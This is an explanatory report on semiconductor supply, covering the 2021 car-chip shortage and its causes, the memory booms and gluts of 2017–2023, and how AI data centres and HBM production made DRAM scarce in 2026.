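The 5-day inventory figure became the best-known number of the shortage. It came from only 25 companies, as Knight reported in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, and covered only the chips they found hardest to buy. Stocks of other chips may have been much higher.

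The department also used the results to argue for subsidies, saying in a press release that the data confirmed an "urgent need" for Congress to pass a funding bill. Leopold (2022) disagreed in *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data*, arguing that the data mostly confirmed that supply chains were in trouble. The objection is fair, because the answers showed that factories were full but could not show whether new American factories would make the missing chips years later.

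### The Texas freeze and the Renesas fire

In mid-February 2021 a winter storm cut off power and water in Austin, Texas, forcing three chipmakers to stop their factories there. One was NXP, a Dutch company that makes many chips for cars. NXP (2021) announced on 11 March that it had begun restarting the two Austin factories it shut on 15 February, after losing about a month of production. It expected the stoppage to reduce its second-quarter revenue by about $100 million, or 5 per cent of its average quarterly revenue in 2020.

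Samsung's factory in Austin did not return to normal until the end of March. The stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won, as Kim reported in *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (2021). The research firm TrendForce estimated that the factory produced about 5 per cent of the world's 300-millimetre wafers, according to 3DTested's *Samsung's S2 Fab Shutdown in Texas Expected to Impact 1% to 2% of 300mm Capacity*. Losing a whole month of production there would reduce a year's world output by about 0.4 per cent.

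On 19 March a plating machine caught fire at the Naka Factory in Hitachinaka, north-east of Tokyo. The factory belonged to Renesas, one of the largest makers of microcontrollers for cars. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) reported that the fire burned 600 square metres, about 5 per cent of the clean room on that floor, and 11 machines, about 2 per cent of those in the building. But production on the two floors was integrated, so it stopped throughout the building.

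Other factories could make about two-thirds of the products, but demand was so high that they could not take them all at once. Renesas later found damage to another 12 machines and estimated the lost sales at about 13 billion yen a month. It restarted the building on 17 April and reached full production on 24 June. It then expected shipments to return to normal around the third week of July, four months after the fire.

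Car production had started to fall before either event, so they cannot have caused the shortage. They made it worse for car makers than the affected plants' small share of world output suggests, because NXP and Renesas sold so much to the car industry and few customers had stock left to bridge the gap. Stocks and spare capacity at other suppliers had kept chipmakers going after the 1993 explosion at Niihama, but both were lacking in 2021.

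### Lockdowns and shipping

Car makers' worst quarter was the third of 2021, when they lost production of an estimated 3.5 million vehicles, according to S&P Global Mobility. By then the Texas factories had long been running again and Renesas was recovering. But The Edge Malaysia (2021) reported that Covid-19 restrictions were keeping workers out of factories in Malaysia and Vietnam. Many companies send their chips to South-East Asia for packaging and testing, and car makers can't use the chips on a finished wafer until they have been cut apart and packaged. Toyota cut its output by 400,000 vehicles over September and October, according to Choo (2021). The pressure on supply eased somewhat when the restrictions were loosened that autumn.

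Shipping was also disrupted, with ships waiting outside Los Angeles, Long Beach, Shanghai and other large ports. *Bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul, attributed the delays across the world economy to pandemic disruption at a time of strong demand. It also noted that producers who had dropped suppliers early in the pandemic struggled to win them back, according to the summary in Conversable Economist's *The Bottleneck Story* (2021). Car makers had much the same experience.

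The evidence that transport problems held back the supply of chips is weaker. Chips are small and valuable, and most of them travel by air. Semico's president mentioned transport problems only as an aggravating factor, and the main bottlenecks in the Commerce Department's survey were all in production.

### Double ordering and longer waits

Fear of the shortage added to demand. In March 2021 Liu said tension between the United States and China had led some companies to double up on orders, according to Bloomberg's *U.S.-China Tensions Worsen Chip Crunch, TSMC Chairman Says* (2021). Other companies were rushing to take customers from the Chinese phone maker Huawei, which American sanctions had crippled. McKinsey estimated that stockpiling by makers of phones and other wireless devices raised their demand by 5 to 10 per cent, an increase equal to a third of all chip sales to the car industry.

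Later that year Liu told TIME that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products, so somebody had to be hoarding them. TSMC compared data from different sources to find out which customers really needed chips, and delayed some orders from those that didn't.

Hoarding is consistent with the Commerce Department's finding that stocks had almost run out, because the department asked about the hardest chips to find. A company with 5 days' supply of one microcontroller may have months' worth of the other parts for the same circuit board, which it cannot use until the microcontroller arrives.

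Longer lead times can increase orders even when buyers are honest and calm. Suppose a company uses 100 chips a week. If delivery takes 14 weeks, it needs to have 1,400 chips on order. If delivery takes 27 weeks, it needs 2,700. The chipmaker receives orders for an extra 1,300 chips although the company uses no more than before, and those orders make the queue even longer. If the wait falls back to 14 weeks, the company can skip 13 weeks of orders. Economists call it the bullwhip effect when swings in orders grow as they pass from customers to suppliers. Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul thought that this effect had aggravated the bottlenecks.

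The investment firm Susquehanna tracked the average wait across the industry:

| Month | Average lead time (weeks) |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | 13.6 |
| Spring 2021 | 16 |
| August 2021 | 21 |
| December 2021 | 25.8 |
| February 2022 | 26.2 |
| May 2022 | 27.1 |

The average chip lead time roughly doubled in two years. Part of the measured rise between August and December 2021 came from Susquehanna adding new data and revising its earlier estimates, according to SemiMedia's *Bloomberg: Chip lead time extended to 25.8 weeks*. Lead times also varied widely by product. In February 2022, buyers of microcontrollers waited 35.7 weeks, SemiMedia reported the following month.

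Susquehanna analyst Chris Rolland warned in spring 2021 that chipmakers might be shipping more than customers needed, according to Bloomberg (2021). The previous peak in lead times, in 2018, came just before a year of falling sales. Some chipmakers tried to separate real orders from precautionary ones. Microchip, an American maker of microcontrollers, offered priority to customers who placed orders for at least 12 months and gave up the right to cancel. Previously, customers could cancel up to 90 days before delivery.

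### Vehicles not built

S&P Global Mobility compared car makers' announcements of lost production with its own estimates of what they had planned to build. From this comparison, it estimated that the chip shortage reduced production by 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023.

Other estimates for 2021 are similar. The U.S. Department of Commerce used a figure of nearly 8 million. The research firm LMC Automotive counted about 10 million, according to City A.M.'s *Automotive production plunges as industry builds 10 million less cars*, but that included losses from other supply chain problems. The Chicago Fed's much larger figure of 35 million is the gap between production in 2020–2022, partly projected, and three years at the 2019 level, so it also includes losses from the factory closures of spring 2020.

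Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the size or length of the shortage. In May 2021 AlixPartners predicted a loss of 3.9 million vehicles for the year, about half of its later forecast. That July the Cleveland Fed paper *Semiconductor Shortages and Vehicle Production and Prices* (Krolikowski and Naggert, 2021) predicted that the effects would subside within six to nine months. American car factories took until August 2022 to return to their 2019 output.

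Car makers put the chips they had into their most profitable models and cut discounts, and some made more profit from fewer cars.

### How the shortage eased

The shortage ended at different times for different chips. Power-management chips showed the first signs of improvement in August 2021, according to SemiMedia (2021), although their lead times later lengthened again. Demand for consumer electronics cooled during 2022 because people who had bought a new laptop or phone in the pandemic did not need another. Rolland told fDi Intelligence that lead times had fallen because of weaker demand and, to a lesser extent, greater supply.

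Microcontrollers took longer. Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* (2023) found that lead times averaged 27 weeks in January 2023, 9 fewer than a year earlier but still nearly three times the level before the pandemic. Bain's data differ from Susquehanna's, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.

Car makers recovered partly by planning production around chip deliveries, which had become more predictable, and some reduced the number of chips in each car. Chipmakers also moved some capacity from phones and PCs to cars, reversing their shift in 2020. By July 2023 S&P Global Mobility judged that chips were no longer limiting car production, since the supply was enough for 22 million vehicles a quarter, or 88 million a year, about as many as the industry built in 2019. But it added that demand still exceeded supply for several types of chip, and that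 the underlying lack of mature-node capacity remained. That November, Politano (2023) declared in *Car Markets at the End of the Chip Shortage* that the chip shortage that had held back car production was over.

New factories came too late to help the worst-hit car makers much. Chipmakers reacted quickly, and sales of chipmaking equipment rose 44 per cent in 2021 to a record $102.6 billion (SEMI, 2022). But large additions to capacity were not due until the end of 2022 or early 2023, when demand for consumer electronics was already weak.

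### The CHIPS Act and similar laws

The shortage helped persuade governments to pay for chip factories. The US Congress approved such a programme at the start of 2021 but did not fund it. In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which provided about $52 billion. That same month, American car production returned to its 2019 level.

Supporters of the law also had the longer-term aim of raising the American share of the world's chipmaking capacity, which had fallen from 37 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2020. Officials regarded that decline as a risk to national security. The law offered less to car makers. It set aside only $2 billion for mature-node chips, and the Chicago Fed expected companies to build factories mainly for the more profitable advanced chips. Those factories would take three to five years to start production.

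Liu doubted that building chip factories in more countries would make supply safer, since one factory covers only one stage of production. A chip made in Arizona may still have to go to Asia for packaging. The Texas freeze is another reason for caution, because it stopped factories that were already in the United States. But a country with more factories of its own is less exposed to a war or blockade around Taiwan, neither of which happened in 2021.

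Other governments took similar steps. The European Commission wanted to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030. In February 2022 it was preparing a law to support research and factories (Furlonger, *Do you want chips with that?*, 2022), and the European Chips Act came into force in September 2023. South Korea offered incentives for chipmakers to invest $450 billion by 2030. Japan subsidised a TSMC factory in Kumamoto, with the car parts maker Denso among its shareholders, to make chips on older processes, closer to the kind car makers had lacked.

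In October 2022 the Chicago Fed warned that so much investment and public money could lead to oversupply and lower prices. Memory prices were already falling steeply.

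## Memory booms and gluts from 2017 to 2023

By late 2022 the memory market was in its second slump in four years. The first had followed the boom of 2017 and 2018, which was due in large part to demand from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres.

### Cloud servers and the boom of 2017–2018

Cloud providers use virtualisation software to make one physical server behave like several. Each of these virtual machines needs its own memory, so fitting more customers on a server requires more DRAM. Patel and colleagues name this as a main cause of the boom, along with programs that used more memory. Server DRAM also earned makers more than memory for PCs and phones.

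Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft were building data centres. Liu (2017), in *Demand for Servers in Data Centers Will be a Major Driving Force*, estimated that an average data centre needed 10 to 20 million gigabytes of server DRAM. Liu expected large buyers to pay $300 for a 32-gigabyte module in early 2018. At that price, the memory for an average data centre would cost $94 million to $188 million.

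Supply grew slowly, which the research firm IC Insights blamed on a lack of major new fabs and poor yields on the newest processes, in an analysis carried by the hardware news site TechPowerUp. IC Insights' *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018) put the growth in bits at 20 per cent in 2017, half the rate of 2016. The price per bit rose by 47 per cent, the largest annual increase since 1978 and slightly more than in the 1988 shortage. Together these raised the makers' revenue by 77 per cent. Most of that growth came from higher prices, unlike in the 1990s boom.

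Prices rose for nine quarters in a row from the third quarter of 2016, according to TrendForce's *Research Reports*. Estimates of the total rise differ widely. IC Insights' *DRAM Market Braces For Slower Growth* (2018) gave an average selling price of $6.79 in August 2018, 165 per cent higher than two years earlier. Bajarin's *Memory's $200B Inflection* (2026) put the 2017–2018 increase at about 90 per cent. IC Insights started from a weak year and measured the price per chip, which also rises when each chip holds more bits.

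Phone makers had little room to absorb such price increases. Some were rumoured to be planning 4 gigabytes of memory in their next models instead of 5, and China's economic planning agency intervened against further price rises, TrendForce reported in February 2018.

IC Insights thought high prices were holding back demand. Over 13 months, it found a correlation of −0.88 between the price of DRAM and the annual growth in bits sold, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But the makers' fabs were nearly full, so supply limited sales. Slow growth in supply pushes prices up and would produce the same correlation even if buyers ignored the price.

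### How the boom ended

DRAM makers raised their capital spending by 81 per cent in 2017, to $16.3 billion, and IC Insights expected $22.9 billion in 2018. In October 2018 the firm warned that so much spending would normally lead to a surge in capacity and a rapid fall in prices. But it said this might not happen, because the newest processes needed more manufacturing steps and 80 per cent more clean-room space for each wafer produced, so the same money added fewer bits than before.

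Prices began to fall that quarter. DRAM revenue dropped 18.3 per cent from the previous quarter, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Revenue Took a Turn for the Worse in 4Q18* (2019). Customers had large stocks and bought little, while makers produced far more than they sold. Samsung Electronics (2019) told investors that its memory shipments and prices had fallen because data-centre customers were adjusting their inventories. It expected the market to improve in the second half of 2019, and argued that supply and demand would stay stable in the longer term because memory production had become so hard and expensive to expand.

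The recovery did not come in 2019. DRAM contract prices dropped by nearly 30 per cent in the first quarter, the sharpest quarterly fall since 2011, according to TrendForce's *First Quarter DRAM Contract Prices See a Rare, Large Down-Correction* (2019). Gartner (2020), a research firm, found that the oversupply lasted all year. It blamed a sudden fall in demand from hyperscalers, which revealed how much memory the makers of computers and other equipment had in stock. The equipment makers needed half the year to use up the excess, and by then the memory makers had excess stock of their own. The average price fell by 47.4 per cent in 2019 and DRAM revenue by 37.5 per cent.

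Patel and colleagues blame faster growth in supply as well as weaker demand. If Gartner's average is a price per bit, its two percentages work out to makers selling about 19 per cent more memory in 2019 than in 2018. That is close to the 20 per cent growth of 2017, a year of severe shortage. Production outpaced sales at the end of 2018, so supply played a part, but the main change was that a few very large customers stopped adding to their stocks.

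The slump hurt the makers less than the fall in prices suggests. At the end of 2018 Samsung's DRAM business still had an operating margin of 66 per cent, meaning that it kept 66 cents of each dollar of sales after running costs and the wear on its fabs. SK Hynix and Micron each kept 58 cents, so prices could have halved without pushing any of the three into a loss. The makers still cut their investment plans for 2019 to steady prices, according to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory division.

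### The closest precedent for 2026

Patel and colleagues note that people in the industry often compare the boom of 2026 with that of 2017–2018. In both, a handful of companies building data centres competed for DRAM with the makers of PCs and phones. The main sellers in both were Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which took 96 per cent of DRAM revenue at the end of 2018. Analysts also argued in both booms that finer manufacturing processes no longer added bits as quickly as before, which would make a glut less likely. They were right about the engineering in 2018, but the market still crashed, because a pause in orders can create a surplus without any new fabs.

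The 2026 boom is much larger, though. Bajarin forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 275 to 300 per cent between 2025 and 2027, about three times the rise he gives for 2017–2018, and from a revenue base about three times as large. Both DRAM and NAND flash were scarce in 2026, whereas in February 2018 NAND prices were already falling while DRAM prices were still rising.

### Memory during the pandemic

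The next upswing was weaker. The lockdowns raised demand for PCs, and in the first half of 2020 hyperscalers rushed to add servers. NAND prices surged, but by the second half of the year there was too much NAND again, according to Gartner (2021).

DRAM followed later, with contract prices rising for only three quarters, all in 2021. TrendForce's *Contract Prices of PC DRAM Expected to Decline by 0-5% in 4Q21* (2021) put the increase for PC memory at 25 per cent in the second quarter and 3 to 8 per cent in the third, or about 29 to 35 per cent over both. DRAM revenue grew by 40.4 per cent in 2021 to $92.5 billion, according to Gartner (2022). Quarterly revenue peaked that year at $26.0 billion, still below the 2018 record of $28.2 billion, according to IC Insights figures reported by SemiMedia.

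Part of this demand was stockpiling. Patel and colleagues write that computer makers, hyperscalers and distributors placed years' worth of orders, sometimes with two or three suppliers at once. By mid-2021, buyers held relatively high stocks of DRAM because they had bought so much in the first half of the year, according to TrendForce figures on TechPowerUp.

Car makers were short of mature-node chips until well into 2022, but memory prices began to fall in the last quarter of 2021. Memory makers were still increasing bit output quickly, mostly by moving to finer processes. TrendForce's *DRAM Prices Projected to Enter Period of Downswing in 2022* forecast that DRAM supply would grow by 17.9 per cent in 2022, far faster than mature-node capacity was growing.

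The shortage of other chips also reduced demand for memory, because PC makers did not need more DRAM for laptops they could not finish. By the end of 2021 they held at least 10 weeks' supply of DRAM, and TrendForce's *Overall DRAM Output Decreased Nearly 6% QoQ in 4Q21* (2022) described memory as relatively abundant while factories were short of many other parts.

### The glut of 2022–2023

TrendForce had expected a mild downturn. In autumn 2021 it forecast that the supply of DRAM would grow only 1.6 percentage points faster than demand in 2022, that the average price would fall by 15 to 20 per cent and that revenue would hardly change. For the first half of the year this looked about right. Then sales collapsed, as TrendForce's later figures show:

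| Quarter | DRAM revenue ($ billion) | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 25.6 | – |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 18.2 | −28.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 12.3 | −32.5% |
| First quarter of 2023 | 9.7 | −21.2% |

The first two revenue figures follow from the later ones and the percentage changes. In three quarters, revenue fell by 62 per cent.

Demand for consumer electronics weakened first. Server makers and cloud companies kept buying until the third quarter of 2022, when they too began to reduce their stocks. Contract prices fell by 10 to 15 per cent that quarter, and TrendForce (2022) compared the drop in revenue with the one in the 2008 financial crisis. In the fourth quarter, server memory had the largest price falls, with contract prices down 23 to 28 per cent for DDR4, the established standard, and 30 to 35 per cent for the newer DDR5, according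 to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Fell by More Than 30% for 4Q22* (2023). NAND contract prices fell by 20 to 25 per cent in the same quarter, TechPowerUp reported.

Hutcheson's figure of 31 weeks of memory in stock dates from the first quarter of 2023. This measure divides the stock by the rate of sales, so it rises both when unsold chips pile up and when customers buy less. If sales had then stayed flat and makers had produced a fifth less than they sold, the stock would have shrunk by one week's sales every five weeks, taking about two years to fall from 31 weeks to 10. Hutcheson found that conditions were back to normal by 2024, so a recovery in sales must have accounted for much of the decline.

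All three large makers lost money on DRAM in the first quarter of 2023, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Q1 Revenues Decline 21.2% QoQ* (2023). Their profit margins were thinner going into this slump than before the last one. At the end of 2021, profit was 50% of DRAM sales at Samsung, 45% at SK Hynix and 41% at Micron, so halving prices would have erased it unless costs fell too. Bajarin put the revenue of the entire memory industry, including NAND, at $85–90 billion in 2023, less than DRAM alone had brought in during 2021.

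### Who cut production

SK Hynix announced production cuts in the last quarter of 2022, and Micron reduced output at its plants in Taiwan and Hiroshima. Samsung at first shipped more memory and cut prices more aggressively than its rivals, and its share of DRAM revenue rose from about 41 to 45 per cent in one quarter. It was also starting pilot production at a new fab, P3L. Memory makers had also struggled to coordinate limits on output in 1997.

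With only three large makers, however, Samsung soon had its own losses to consider, and by May 2023 it had joined the other two in cutting production. TrendForce expected Samsung to use 77 per cent of its DRAM capacity in the second quarter, Micron 74 per cent and SK Hynix 82 per cent.

The cuts in NAND were deeper. According to Ao (2023), in *NAND Flash Prices Expected to Stabilize and Rebound in Q4*, Samsung cut production by 50 per cent from September 2023, mainly in older chips with fewer than 128 layers of memory cells. Ao expected other makers to follow and NAND prices to hold steady or rise by up to 5 per cent in the fourth quarter.

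### Whether the glut held back new factories

Thomas Coughlin, of the consulting firm Coughlin Associates, traced the 2026 shortage to this slump in an article that IEEE Spectrum (2026) published on 10 February. In Coughlin's account, hyperscalers stockpiled memory during the pandemic and prices rose. When they stopped buying in 2022, prices collapsed, and memory makers cut production to keep prices from falling below cost. He argues that this left the makers so wary that they invested little or nothing in new capacity in 2024 and most of 2025.

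Coughlin's account of the slump needs two corrections. PC and phone makers cut their purchases before the hyperscalers did. And the 50 per cent production cut that Coughlin attributed to Samsung matches its cut in NAND. DRAM makers kept about three-quarters or more of their capacity running, and the later shortage was most severe in DRAM.

"Little or no investment" is too strong, though the makers' spending fits the argument better in 2023 and 2024 than in 2025. In October 2022 SK Hynix said it would cut its investment for the following year by more than half. Micron's annual accounts show that its capital spending fell from $12.1 billion in the financial year that ended in September 2022 to $7.7 billion the next year, then rose to $8.4 billion in the year to August 2024. But SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to build a new DRAM fab at Cheongju in South Korea, and Micron spent $15.9 billion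 in the year to August 2025, more than before the slump.

But much of that money could not produce extra conventional DRAM by early 2026. Part of it paid for HBM, and part for buildings that were still unfinished. Micron's new fab in Idaho will not start making DRAM until mid-2027, according to Bajarin. To ease the shortage in early 2026 with a new fab, the makers would have had to decide to build it in about 2022 or 2023. At that time they were losing money and had more than half a year's stock. The glut convincingly explains why they did not build then, and the lack of new fabs from those years probably contributed more to the shortage than the caution of 2025.

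It is harder to say how much of this caution came from the pandemic. Patel and colleagues write that the slump of 2018–2019 had already made memory makers reluctant to expand in 2020, and TrendForce called their expansion plans conservative in autumn 2021, before the glut. The pandemic boom and its collapse reinforced this caution.

Makers also misjudged demand after the glut had cleared. Lockwood, who writes about data-centre storage, blames the shortage of both DRAM and NAND on the missing fabs and on unexpected demand from AI. In early 2025 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were planning to end production of DDR4. According to Hutcheson, those plans looked reasonable when the United States raised tariffs that April, because a slowdown seemed likely in the second half of the year. By November the makers were still producing DDR4, which then cost more than DDR5.

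## How AI data centres made memory scarce

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush to build AI data centres, and memory makers began to move production to HBM. The shortage came when data centres were also buying far more conventional DRAM, while makers could increase output only slowly and had sold most of their stock. It is usually explained by HBM leaving too few wafers for other memory. HBM does use a lot of wafers, but its share grew too little between 2025 and 2026 to explain the shortage on its own.

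### How HBM is built

AI processors can calculate faster than memory can supply them with data. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Micron said that the computing speed of AI processors roughly triples every two years, while the speed of memory such as HBM less than doubles, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

HBM gets its speed by transferring many bits at once. An ordinary PC memory module has 64 data lines. A stack of HBM3E, the main type in 2025, has about a thousand, and a stack of the newer HBM4 has about two thousand. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires, so the stack sits next to the processor in the same package, on a thin layer with very fine wiring called an interposer.

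To build a stack, the maker thins DRAM chips and piles them on a base chip, which passes data to and from the processor. Thousands of vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, run through the layers. According to Micron, a 12-layer HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes and delivers more than 2.8 terabytes a second, fast enough for a processor to read the whole stack in about 13 thousandths of a second. A processor with eight of these stacks has 96 DRAM chips beside it, and the chips' combined area can be more than eight times the processor's.

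### Why HBM needs three times the wafers

The best-known figure for HBM's wafer use comes from the manufacturer Micron. In March 2024, Micron said in its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same manufacturing process. It expected the ratio to be higher for HBM4. TrendForce reported that, according to Micron's Sumit Sadana, making 100 bits of HBM3E means giving up about 300 bits of ordinary memory.

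Micron attributes the difference to the chip's design, its packaging and the difficulty of making it. The vias take up space on every chip, as do the circuits that let the processor use many blocks of cells at once. An HBM3E chip has 128 of these blocks, and an HBM4 chip has 256. The extra circuits hold no data, so fewer bits fit on a wafer.

Stacking then wastes some good chips, because a stack works only if every layer does. If each layer has a 98 per cent chance of working once it is in place, a 12-layer stack has a 78 per cent chance (0.98¹²), and the maker loses more than a fifth of its stacks.

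Micron's investors benefit if memory stays scarce, so its ratio is worth checking against TrendForce's figures. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 HBM used 18 per cent of DRAM wafers and supplied 8 per cent of the bits. Conventional DRAM therefore supplied 92 per cent of the bits from 82 per cent of the wafers, so each of its wafers held (92 ÷ 82) ÷ (8 ÷ 18), or about 2.5 times, as many bits as an HBM wafer. TrendForce's forecasts for the end of 2026 and 2027 give a ratio of about 2.9 in both years. Three to one is a reasonable approximation, but these forecasts do not show the higher ratio that Micron expects.

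### How much conventional DRAM the switch took away

In earlier estimates reported by Mochizuki, TrendForce put HBM's share of DRAM wafers at 19 per cent in 2025 and 23 per cent in 2026. The table shows how this change affects the number of bits produced if makers process 100 wafers in both years. One unit is the number of bits on a wafer of conventional DRAM, and a wafer of HBM holds a third of a unit.

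| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for HBM | 19 | 23 | +21% |
| Wafers for conventional DRAM | 81 | 77 | −5% |
| Units of HBM | 6.3 | 7.7 | +21% |
| Units of conventional DRAM | 81 | 77 | −5% |
| Total units | 87.3 | 84.7 | −3% |

Conventional DRAM loses 5 per cent of its output, and the industry loses 3 per cent of its bits. In a market this inelastic, such a loss can raise prices considerably, but it is smaller than a normal year's growth in supply. In December 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) forecast that the industry would ship about 20 per cent more DRAM bits in 2026. If HBM's share of those bits rises from 8 to 9 per cent, as TrendForce estimated, the supply of conventional DRAM still grows by about 19 per cent.

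The cumulative effect of HBM is larger. If makers had used all 100 wafers for conventional DRAM, they would have produced 100 units in 2026, not 84.7. But much of the switch to HBM took place before prices soared. It was probably faster in 2025, when TrendForce expected HBM demand to grow by more than 130 per cent, against about 70 per cent in 2026. HBM took up capacity that makers could otherwise have used to meet the jump in demand for conventional DRAM.

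### Conventional DRAM in data centres

An AI server needs ordinary memory as well as HBM because its main processors, which prepare data and distribute work, have their own DRAM. In all, it contains roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional server, according to *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026).

Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, has increased this demand. Training a model mainly occupies AI processors, but inference also involves searching databases, running programs and storing results, and ordinary servers do much of that work. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) found that the growth of inference had led cloud companies to build general-purpose servers alongside AI servers. They therefore began to buy ordinary server memory modules in many sizes, having previously concentrated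 on HBM and the largest modules.

AI servers are also moving from about one main processor for every four AI processors towards one for each, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. If each main processor kept the same amount of memory, this would quadruple the conventional DRAM per AI processor.

Server shipments also grew faster than memory makers had planned for. In the autumn of 2025 Micron expected them to grow by about 10 per cent that year. By December it had raised that forecast to the high teens, and its estimate of growth in DRAM bit demand from the high teens to just over 20 per cent.

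Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that servers accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of memory demand in 2026, up from around 30 per cent before the AI boom, Roytburg reported. A rise from 30 to 65 per cent would halve the share left for phones, PCs, cars and everything else, so total output would have to double to give those buyers as much memory as before. HBM makes up only about a tenth of DRAM bits, so if Jefferies measured demand in bits, most of the memory going into servers is conventional.

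Other buyers also wanted more memory. Reuters reported that as memory makers moved away from older products, traditional data centres and PC users were replacing their machines, and phones were selling better than expected. Many people replaced their PCs because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10. According to Micron, the share of flagship phones with 12 gigabytes of DRAM more than doubled in a year, to 59 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

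### Phone memory in servers

Data centres also began to compete with phone makers for LPDDR, a low-power kind of DRAM. Phones use it to save battery life. In a data centre, it reduces the electricity bill and leaves more power for processors. Micron says its low-power server modules use a third of the power of ordinary ones.

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would use LPDDR5 with its processors for inference by the end of 2026. Roytburg points out that this put Nvidia in competition with Apple, Samsung and every maker of Android phones for this memory. With Micron's newest modules, a single rack of servers can hold more than 50 terabytes of LPDDR. That is as much as in more than 4,000 phones with 12 gigabytes each, and almost four times the HBM in a rack of 72 Blackwell processors.

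Nvidia's announcement extended an existing trend, since TrendForce lists low-power DRAM among the types of memory that cloud companies were already buying for AI. It still matters for phone makers, who were now bidding against data centres for the same kind of chip. They had little use for HBM, so its growth had affected them only through memory makers' decisions about what to produce.

### Why supply grew slowly

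Memory makers could not open new fabs quickly because they had started so few during and just after the glut of 2022–2023. They had to get more bits from their existing fabs, mainly by moving to finer processes. Micron expected most of its DRAM growth in 2026 to come from its newest process, 1-gamma.

A new process puts more bits on each wafer but can reduce the number of wafers a factory makes, because each wafer needs more manufacturing steps and floor space. Micron reused machines from older lines, and in March 2024 it expected to end its financial year with over 10 per cent less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak. It believed the whole industry was seeing the same effect. If a new process puts 30 per cent more bits on each wafer but the factory makes 12 per cent fewer wafers, output rises by only 14 per cent (1.3 × 0.88 ≈ 1.14).

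In mid-2026, Micron told investors that process changes were also increasing bit output more slowly than before, so the industry needed more wafers and more clean rooms. Clean rooms were taking longer to build because of permitting and shortages of skilled workers and electricity.

NAND flash also ran short, although HBM contains none, partly because clean rooms were scarce. According to Micron, some makers were converting NAND space to DRAM. AI data centres meanwhile needed more solid-state drives. Micron's sales of drives for data centres more than doubled in a single quarter, to over $5 billion.

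### The makers' stocks run out

For much of 2025, memory makers could cover the gap between production and sales from stock. At the end of 2024 they held 13 to 17 weeks' supply of DRAM on average, according to TrendForce figures that Reuters reported. By July 2025 they held 3 to 8 weeks, and by October only 2 to 4.

Makers' DRAM stocks fell by at least 9 weeks' supply, from 13 to 4, in about ten months. If sales had been constant, about a fifth of the DRAM that customers received in those months would have come from stock. The true share was probably lower, because rising sales also reduce the number of weeks a given stock will last. With little stock left, makers in 2026 could sell only about as much as they produced, so customers could face a shortage even if production grew as planned.

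These figures depend on what counts as stock. Micron reported that its DRAM inventory at the end of November 2025 was below 120 days, or 17 weeks. A company's accounts include half-finished wafers, which spend months in the factory, while TrendForce's figures probably cover only chips that are ready to sell.

The makers' shelves were empty, but some of the memory they had sold was in customers' warehouses and not yet in working machines. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) found that large cloud companies had been stockpiling DDR5 for their servers since the third quarter of 2025. The Taiwanese laptop maker ASUS said in November that it had about four months of inventory, including memory.

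### Orders without a limit

In October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price, Reuters reported, citing two people briefed on the talks. The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix in October and November to press for supplies.

These buyers had good reason to care more about getting enough memory than about its price. Mochizuki put the four American companies' combined spending at $217 billion in 2024, about $360 billion in 2025 and an estimated $650 billion in 2026. A company that has paid for land, power and processors loses more from an unfinished data centre than from expensive memory. Car makers that lacked a cheap chip in 2021 were in a similar position.

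When a customer places an open-ended order for everything a maker can supply, the maker can't tell how much is for real needs, how much is a precautionary stock and how much is meant to keep memory from a rival. During the pandemic, makers at least had an order quantity that they could compare with the customer's sales.

Cloud companies were willing to pay more to secure supply, so other buyers had to match their prices to keep their allocation, according to DRAMeXchange. In December Micron said it could not meet demand in any part of its market.

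### OpenAI's letters of intent

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory for Stargate, its programme of very large data centres. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two makers planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer start is a wafer that enters production.

SK Group (2025), the parent of SK Hynix, said 900,000 wafers a month was more than double the whole industry's capacity for HBM. TrendForce cited Korean press reports that SK Hynix's own HBM capacity was about 160,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware calculated in *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM* that 900,000 wafers might represent around 40 per cent of total DRAM output, which implies a total of about 2.25 million wafers a month.

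Later accounts sometimes treated this as a purchase. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, said OpenAI had "reportedly secured agreements" for up to 900,000 wafers a month, or roughly 40 per cent of world output. But SK Group's announcement left the volumes for later talks. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) described the number as a production target, not a binding order. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported that neither company announced a new memory deal when Altman visited both again at the end of October 2026.

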